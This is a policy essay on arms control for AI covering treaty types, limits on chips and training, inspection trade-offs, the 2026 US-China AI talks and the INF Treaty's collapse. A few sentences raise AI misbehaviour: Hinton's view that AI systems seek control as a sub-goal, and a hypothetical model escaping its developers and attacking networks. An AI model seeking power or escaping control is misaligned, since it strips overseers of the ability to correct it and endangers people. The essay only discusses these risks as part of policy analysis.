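# Arms control for AI: why a comprehensive treaty is hard, and whether to regulate compute, data or uses

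## What arms control is and which parts of AI it could limit

Arms control is the limiting of weapons by agreement between states. It is broader than disarmament, because an agreement may abolish a weapon, cap the number each side keeps, or forbid one way of using it. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), apply the term to agreements over "the research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons, so states can set limits at any stage from research to battlefield use.

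Four kinds of agreement are common. Non-proliferation agreements are meant to stop a technology from spreading. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors check that their civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Bans on possession forbid a weapon but not the technology behind it. A party to the 1997 landmine treaty may make explosives for other purposes, but it may not produce or stockpile anti-personnel mines. Numerical limits cap how many weapons a state may have, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Restrictions on use govern conduct in war. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, though armies may still use "dazzlers" that blind for a moment.

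Arms control does not have to take the form of a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which restrains exports of certain missiles, has no legal force, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs without signing an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that legal status makes little difference to whether restraint lasts. States comply mostly because they expect a rival to answer a violation in kind. Confidence-building measures are weaker than any of these arrangements. They are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

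### The parts of a working agreement

An arms control agreement that is meant to last needs an obligation that both sides read the same way, an object that someone can count or at least recognise, a way to check compliance, and some response when a party cheats. New START is a useful example because it had all four.

According to *The Aftermath*, a 2026 account by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, and could own no more than 800 launchers in total. The 800 ceiling was meant to prevent breakout, a sudden move beyond the agreed limits, since a state with hundreds of spare launchers in storage could expand its deployed force quickly. Launchers were easy to count because missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers are large and few. The two sides checked compliance through on-site inspections, regular data exchanges and national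 technical means. The last are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which need no access to the other's territory.

The response to violations was the least formal part of the treaty. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, it stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in return. No court ruled on the matter and nobody paid a fine. Even without inspections, the US government used its own technical means to judge that Russia had stayed near the warhead limit and may have slightly exceeded it for part of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding curbs on deploying strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

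Other agreements work with much less machinery for checking compliance. Lamberth and Scharre surveyed them in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT provide for inspectors. The SALT agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites. A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas had no checking procedure at all, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any country broke it. On their account, the important thing is whether a state can observe, by some means, that its rival is complying. Capital ships under construction are easy to see, which may be why the naval treaty of 1922 had no verification provisions,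 but software is harder to observe.

### How an AI system is made

Modern AI systems come out of a production chain, and most proposals for controlling AI pick one link of it.

The chain begins with chips. A small number of companies make the specialised processors that do the arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and other companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Both the chips and the computing power they supply are usually called compute. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them, restrict their sale or monitor the buildings that house them. In October 2022 the United States acted alone to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made in factories outside the United States with American equipment. This is an export control rather than arms control in the strict sense, because China did not agree to it, but a treaty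 could also limit chips.

Besides chips, developers need data for the model to learn from, algorithms that turn data and compute into a working system, and engineers who can make a large training run succeed. A treaty could try to restrict any of these, for instance by locking away the most dangerous scientific data. But ideas spread more easily than hardware, and better algorithms make limits on hardware less effective. Lamberth and Scharre cite ImageNet, a database that researchers use to test image recognition. The compute needed to reach a given score on it halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, falling by a factor of about four thousand. Any fixed limit on compute would therefore have permitted far more capability at the end of the period than at the start.

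Training combines these inputs. The chips run the data through the model repeatedly, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its output improves. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023, training the largest models took thousands of chips running for weeks, and independent estimates put the cost of the final run at millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions. Because frontier training is so large, a treaty could require states to declare it, or forbid it above a certain amount of computation. Even leaky chip controls might limit it, since a violator who smuggled in fifty chips would still be far short of the thousands needed.

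Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, and regulators have much less leverage once that file exists. Running a trained model (inference) takes far less compute than training it, at least for a single copy. Anyone with the file can duplicate it or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose without repeating the original training. Some developers publish their parameters as open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Parameters can also leak. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA language model, but the model leaked onto the message board 4chan. Controls at this stage would have to include security against theft and rules about release. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that chip export controls may need to be paired with export controls on models trained above some threshold of compute.

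The last stage is application, when someone uses the model in a chatbot, a coding tool or a targeting system. A treaty could prohibit particular applications without restricting the earlier stages. Rules at this stage are the most precise because they can name the harm itself, but outsiders often see very little of how models are used. Controls on chips and data centres cover things that can be counted, but they affect a hospital's model as well as an army's.

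### Weapons, and AI that is dangerous in any hands

People who want arms control for AI have different fears, and treating those fears as one causes a lot of confusion.

One concern is how armed forces use AI. The main example is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics worry that such weapons will kill the wrong people or leave nobody accountable. Others worry about AI in nuclear command, where an error could start a war.

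The other concern is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose users need not be soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre point out that highly capable general models come with security-relevant abilities built in, including the ability to help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Some researchers also fear that developers will lose control of a very advanced system. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, relays the argument of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023. Hinton argues that AI systems pursue sub-goals on the way to their final task, and that gaining control is a useful sub-goal because power makes almost any task easier. McNamara also reports that sceptics saw little hard evidence of a threat to human existence and thought the comparison with nuclear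 weapons drew attention away from more realistic dangers, such as malfunctions in national infrastructure.

The remedies differ however that dispute is settled. An agreement among states that a human must approve every strike would deal directly with autonomous drones. It would not address a model that helps an amateur build a pathogen, or one that its own maker cannot control, because no strike takes place and perhaps no army is involved. A cap on the computation anyone may use to train a model would slow development of the most advanced models, but it would not stop software that picks out a vehicle in a video feed, which can be small enough to train under the cap.

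So the concern about weapons suggests restricting uses, or physical features that others can see. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small anti-personnel drones. A rule that allowed "dumb" drones but banned clever ones would be very hard to verify, so states could instead ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because a satellite can see a missile more easily than what is inside its warhead.

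Proposals to address the danger of frontier AI focus on chips and training, because the danger already exists by the time anyone uses the model. Calling such limits "arms control" stretches the term, since a frontier model is not a weapon. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which puts inspectors into civilian nuclear facilities because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Concerns about frontier AI and military AI also overlap in practice, because armies and businesses use the same chips and often the same models. A state that gives up large training runs for the sake of safety therefore gives up military options too.

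### Why AI is not like a missile

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, so it is hard to write a treaty obligation that limits it. "No gas" was a rule that soldiers on both sides could understand, but the CNAS paper compares "no AI" to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Much of what armies want from AI is also routine, such as predicting when an engine will need repair or sorting images, and it is not obvious which of these uses a treaty should forbid or how to draw the line.

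This objection defeats a ban on all military AI but is weaker against narrower rules. States did write rules for particular products of industrialisation, including submarines and aircraft, and when those rules failed in wartime, unclear definitions were not the cause. Everyone knew what a submarine was, but the law required it to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left it vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchantman. Germany tried at first to comply in the First World War but later abandoned the restraint. "Small armed drone" may be as clear a category as "submarine", but whether a state could keep the rule in a war without putting itself at too great a disadvantage is a separate and probably harder question.

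Governments develop nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, but private companies lead in AI. McNamara observes that the US military now depends far more on civilian innovation than it did in the Cold War. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to impose the limits on its own firms, despite commercial pressure and its own wish to stay ahead. A treaty limiting general AI would also require a larger sacrifice than one limiting ballistic missiles, because it may hold back medicine and energy research.

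AI is also hard to limit because a model can be copied onto a storage device, whereas building a second missile takes a factory. A guided bomb with forbidden software can look exactly like one without it, and a state could comply during an inspection, then update the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider fixing the permitted code permanently into the hardware, or installing devices that monitor the software continuously and raise an alarm at any change. They note that with such monitoring, an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could look like a violation. They judge inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of fast updates. Chips and data centres are the parts of AI that most resemble missile silos, which largely explains why so many proposals start there.

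### What the law covers now

The general law of war applies to AI weapons as it does to any others, and it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The only international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions cover nearly everything that arms control would be meant to limit.

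The convention also does not appear to be in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States but not China or Russia, and one ratification, by the European Union.

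As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits either military AI or frontier AI. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva closed in November with a plan to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The same week, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Presidents Trump and Xi had an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

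## Why rival states seldom agree to limit weapons

Rival states seldom agree to limit weapons they expect to need, so the lack of an AI treaty is unsurprising. Most arming, past and present, has gone on without agreed limits, even though it is expensive. Armed forces consumed about 2.2 per cent of the world's output in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as a puzzle. Both sides in an arms race spend heavily to reach some balance of power. If they can roughly foresee that balance, they could settle their disputes on the same terms now and save the money.

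Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states seldom agree to limit weapons because an inspector who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. States often refuse to let inspectors in for this reason. Each side also fears that the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this fear explains less than it seems to. If a state let inspectors see enough of its bases and factories, its rival would discover any cheating in time to respond and would hardly need to trust it.

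### The trade-off between transparency and security

The argument starts with two states, one of which could build a new weapon while the other would like to stop it. Without a deal, the first state has good reason to arm in secret, since stronger states get better terms. Its rival must then either accept this or do something costly, such as building weapons of its own, imposing sanctions or going to war.

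A deal works more or less by bribery. The rival offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws the offer if it catches the other side arming. Coe and Vaynman work out exactly when the bribe is big enough. In any period, a secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the rival still detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and let *G* be what the cheating state gains by having the weapon rather than suffering the punishment. With *δ* as a discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if

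*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating, which is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. A successful attempt is always detected in this model, because the rival can see the finished weapon. The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost of the attempt. Better monitoring makes the deal easier to keep by raising *τ*, while a weapon that would transform the balance of power makes it harder by raising *G*. Holding a state to a hundred nuclear warheads therefore takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden warheads matter far more if the limit is zero.

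Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Sometimes a state's own satellites and spies can meet it, and the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state under suspicion has to let outsiders in, and a security requirement also applies. Inspections must not reveal so much useful military information that the inspecting state would do better to attack or out-arm its rival than to keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if verifying compliance takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

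On this account, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, breaking the deal would leave both sides in the same military position as if they had never signed, so signing would carry no military risk and would save money in the meantime.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two rivals have 100 points to divide. An arms race uses up 20 and leaves each side with 40, while a deal gives each side 50. A state that cheats on the deal gets 80 if it succeeds and 40 if its rival catches it. Satellites alone detect cheating 25 per cent of the time, and inspections can raise that figure. But every extra ten percentage points of detection also gives the inspecting state information it could use in a conflict, worth one point when exposure does the inspected state little harm and three when it does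 a lot.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Inspected state's return from cheating | Inspecting state's return from breaking the deal (cheap exposure) | Inspecting state's return from breaking the deal (costly exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no inspections) | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 60 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| 80% | 48 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 47.5 | 62.5 |

Keeping the deal is worth 50 points to each side, so it survives only if neither can get more by breaking it. If exposure does little harm to the inspected state, an 80 per cent chance of detection is enough, because cheating returns 48 and exploiting the inspections returns 45.5. If exposure does more harm, the inspecting state can get 56.5 by exploiting what it has learnt, and the deal collapses. Cutting detection to 50 per cent removes that incentive but lets the inspected state get 60 by cheating. None of the detection rates in the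 table's last column sustains the deal. Dividing the points differently does not help either, because even with certain detection the inspecting state would need 62.5 and the other at least 40, which is more than the 100 available.

### Does the theory fit the history?

Iraq is the saddest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein's government had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not provide it unaided. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing. But Iraq believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime, which Washington was in fact trying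 to do. So Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American analysts knew how good Iraq was at concealment and did not take the lack of evidence as reassuring. The invasion followed in 2003. (The suspicion was not baseless, since Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.)

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit capital ships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the rare cases where revealing military information seemed to carry little risk, as with the INF Treaty on medium-range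 missiles.

The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off hindered agreement in each setting, but they do not show that it caused all of that spending. Some of these rivals might have failed to agree even with perfectly discreet inspectors.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem is political. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to AI but begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections, which were also opportunities to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. This fits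 Coe and Vaynman's argument well. But each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Opponents of a ban could also exploit a real technical worry, since a bomb set off in a large underground cavity makes a smaller tremor, and they could always insist that any remaining chance of cheating was too much.

Coe and Vaynman think domestic hawks have this power only because the trade-off prevents monitoring that would satisfy them. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives politics a more independent role. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a better way of checking data centres should make an AI treaty much more likely. It may achieve less than its inventors hope if politicians can keep raising the standard of proof. But uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms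 control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book.

### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting many other sites. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, takes little space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases.

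In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why this varies. They point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have managed to control reactors, rockets and ships, so dual use alone cannot rule out a treaty. They focus on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Integration is how deeply the technology runs through the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Poor distinguishability raises the floor described above, because inspectors have to look harder to be sure. Deep integration lowers the ceiling, because inspectors see more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

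Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and a satellite can count them without revealing much about anything else. Biotechnology is harder to inspect in both respects. Daley contrasts silos with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in buildings that may be full of commercially valuable processes. Partly because civilian and weapons facilities are so similar, the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but still has no standing system of international inspection. Negotiations on an inspection protocol also broke down over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls. But companies would have had less to fear for their trade secrets if a weapons plant looked nothing like a vaccine plant.

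AI weapons are hard to inspect because the forbidden part may be software, which cannot be seen from outside. An inspector would have to examine the software, and would probably also learn how the weapon finds its targets and how to fool it. Similar software is also used in maintenance, logistics and civilian products. Rules are easier to verify when they cover behaviour that other states can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could agree on how an unmanned naval vessel must act near other ships, and nobody would need to read its code. This approach would not work for AI inside a nuclear command centre, where rivals cannot observe what it does.

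Large training clusters are harder to classify. Like a missile silo, a cluster is easy to recognise from outside, partly by its demand for power and cooling, but its purpose, like that of fermentation equipment, is much harder to determine. Civilian and military uses are also deeply integrated. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do secret work.

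Better monitoring technology does not easily solve this problem. Daley's central worry is that a government afraid of espionage hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure of its compliance. The rival improves its analysis, perhaps with AI, and catches more cheating from the same data. But the same analysis can be used to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable the country's chips are. The inspected government then has to worry about what future systems might extract from data its rival has stored, so it restricts access again. Engineers hope to break this loop by proving compliance without disclosing other information. Daley says it is conjecture whether that can work against a hostile state.

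According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are least risky where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites, and most risky where a secretive government or its army runs them. American data centres should therefore be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, though that advantage shrinks as private companies take on more military and intelligence work.

### How AI scores on the conditions for success

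Lamberth and Scharre look beyond inspection. They think arms control depends on how much states want it and whether they can make it work. How much states want it depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Armies gave up bullets that leave glass in the body because they cause terrible wounds and offer no special advantage. States have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons have a political value that chemical weapons lack.

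By this test AI looks more like nuclear weapons than gas. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists its possible military benefits, which range from analysing intelligence and recommending targets to back-office work. Even if some of these benefits are doubtful, generals would be reluctant to give them all up. Autonomous weapons have provoked some horror, but many people also expect AI to be more precise and reliable than soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre warn that this belief, even if it is wrong, makes restraint seem less urgent. The dangers of frontier AI may be much greater, but they lie mostly in the future and experts disagree about them, whereas photographs of gassed soldiers showed harm that had already happened.

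Limits on weapons also need to be clear. Total bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. A total ban on AI is out of the question, for the reasons already given, so negotiators would need a narrower rule that is still easy to state. The ban on blinding lasers is one such rule. It prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, without setting technical limits such as power. A similar rule might work for a weapon with one obvious purpose, but not for a general-purpose model, which developers design to do many different tasks.

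States must also be able to keep a rule once they have made it. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target could start the same sequence without anyone deciding to break the rule.

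Of the conditions that favor arms control, frontier AI best meets the need for few parties. Arms control was easier in the Cold War because two superpowers could settle the main points between themselves. The United States and China lead in AI today, so a deal between them would cover much of the frontier, though not all of it. Daley treats his two-country example as a simplification, since other states also host chips and cloud services. A two-country deal on small armed drones would achieve much less, because many more countries can build them.

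Timing may also make agreement harder. Lamberth and Scharre think that weapons are easier to ban before armies depend on them, citing blinding lasers as one example. Lonergan notes that AI tools are already in use in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Any chance to restrict those tools before anyone relies on them is probably disappearing.

### When one side expects to win

All this assumes that some deal would leave both sides better off, but Daley describes a situation in which that might not be true. He imagines a modest agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor it. Neither has to stop any training, and the warning lets each avoid an emergency scramble to catch up. Both might sign if they expect the race to continue without either pulling permanently ahead.

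But if a large enough lead in AI is decisive and lasting, a warning gives the laggard time to respond and so reduces the advantage the leader was racing for. The laggard would gladly sign an agreement, but the leader would have no reason to. A government that wrongly believes it is about to win permanently will refuse just as firmly as one that is right.

Coe and Vaynman offer a partial reply in their work on nuclear weapons. They argue that even a state set on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so a leading state confident of staying ahead could demand now, as a condition of a deal, the concessions it expects to win later. This argument seems to apply poorly to AI. The lagging state would have to accept permanent inferiority based on a forecast it may well reject. Coe and Vaynman also treat arming as a pure cost, which is reasonable for warheads. But a company that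 trains a large AI model also gets something it can sell, so an agreement to stop training saves less than an agreement not to build missiles.

The more hopeful reply is that winning is worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader values victory at 90 and an agreement at 50, so it races. Now suppose it also sees some chance of losing control of the winning system, an outcome it values at minus 400. It should prefer the agreement once that chance exceeds about 8 per cent. Enough fear of losing control can therefore make the leader prefer an agreement even if it feels no generosity towards its rival and does not trust it.

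This argument has merit, but fear alone is not enough to produce an agreement. Each government must also believe that the agreement would stop its rival, which again depends on inspection. Otherwise it would face the same danger with less influence over it. A government may also conclude that AI is dangerous mainly in its rival's hands, and then fear gives it another reason to race. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has come close to that position. AsiaOne reported that he told CNBC in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

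The United States and China show signs of both rivalry and shared concern over AI. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. She also finds that both governments worry about the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, and cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of miscalculation and escalation. China's leaders also worry about threats to Communist Party rule, a fear Washington does not share. Both governments say they want humans to stay in control. So far this has led them to agree on ways to talk to each other, but not on limits to what either may build.

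### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington later that month.

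The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The two countries were due to exchange views again by November. In its statement, which Lonergan also quotes, China was less specific about how the talks would work. It affirmed that the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together against misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The wording resembles that of a 2024 statement by the same two countries about nuclear weapons. The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported.

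Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments had still not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

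Lonergan argues that none of these arrangements is arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or provide for verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures. That seems right, and Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why the two governments could agree on this much. An incident channel easily meets the security requirement because each side decides what to report and so exposes almost nothing. The transparency requirement does not arise because neither side has promised any restraint that the other needs to check. However, a government can stay silent about the incident its rival would most want to know about.

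A hotline could still be useful. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and began attacking American networks, a prompt message from Beijing might stop Washington from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Bessent also looked beyond a hotline, saying on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

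Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit there. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised exchange on AI separately. The official Chinese account, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. In that account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

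The American account included the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described the next day, but the Chinese account did not. Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree on things that their governments leave out of public statements. But the United States would have little basis for accusing China of breaking a promise that only the American side has described. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained at the end of November how the pledge would work.

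The rivalry between the United States and China continued during the Shenzhen summit. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

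## How the INF Treaty worked and why it collapsed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never to build more. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it considered a violation. The treaty had clear limits and unusually thorough inspections and still collapsed, so it is a useful case for studying what might go wrong with an agreement on AI.

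The treaty grew out of a dispute over the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads and could reach most of western Europe but not the United States. Some European leaders doubted that an American president would risk a Soviet attack on New York to defend Bonn. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 new American missiles in Europe and offer talks at the same time. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983 and came back in 1985. By the summer of 1987 Gorbachev had accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981, that neither side have any missiles of this kind.

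### What the treaty banned and how inspectors checked it

The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but only ground-launched ones, so a cruise missile that was illegal on a lorry was legal on a ship. Under the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), if one missile of a type had a forbidden range, every missile of that type was banned, so neither side could exempt a particular batch by claiming it carried less fuel. A similar rule applied to launchers.

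The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so its range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. A cruise missile flies more like an aeroplane and can turn or come down early, so its range was the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. The treaty also let each side test naval and air-launched missiles from land if it used a fixed launcher reserved for testing. This exception later became central to the dispute with Russia.

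By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to a State Department fact sheet (2001). Crews burned or blew up rocket stages and cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could keep the warheads, so the treaty did not require either to reduce its number of nuclear explosives.

Inspectors spent the first 90 days checking what each side had declared, at 133 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. After that, each side could make short-notice visits only to sites named in the treaty. The limit was 20 visits a year at first, then 15, then 10. Both governments had to rely on satellites to monitor everywhere else, and they promised not to hide missiles from them. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

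The most unusual inspections took place at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, where a plant had assembled SS-20s. The plant still made a legal long-range missile, the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and left in a similar canister and railway wagon. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors, living beside the plant, could tell the two apart. They could weigh, measure and scan any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile. They relied heavily on the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look inside its canister.

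Soviet inspectors did the same job at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles used its gates each week, and the inspectors checked the large loads with a tape measure. The equipment took time to install, even with both governments cooperating. The American scanner at Votkinsk was still not working after a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

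Neither team of inspectors could enter the plant it was watching, which limited what it could learn about other weapons and so eased the usual conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring from outside worked because nobody can take a ballistic missile out of a factory unnoticed, as someone could with a trained AI model.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, although the ban had no end date. The Arms Control Association reported that Russian inspectors left Utah, while an American team stayed at Votkinsk under a different treaty, START. After that date, neither side had the right under the INF Treaty to inspect a new missile that worried it.

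### The dispute over a Russian cruise missile

US intelligence noticed Russia testing a new cruise missile in 2008, but could not tell for some time whether it was a naval missile, which would have been legal. The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, without identifying the missile. The United States did not name it as the 9M729 until late 2017. By then, according to American officials, Russia had begun to deploy it.

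*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, is the fullest public account of the American case. Coats alleged that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for a short-range weapon. Each flight looked legal to anyone who did not know that both involved the same missile. Together, the flights gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

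Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed but denied that it violated the treaty. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said in 2018 that the 9M729 was an upgrade of a legal missile and had flown less than 480 km when Russia tested it to its maximum range. He complained that the United States had supplied no objective data, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018). After the treaty ended, Ryabkov called the United States "entirely to blame" in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at the briefing* (2019). He said Washington had wanted to escape limits on its own missiles and had used the 9M729 as a pretext.

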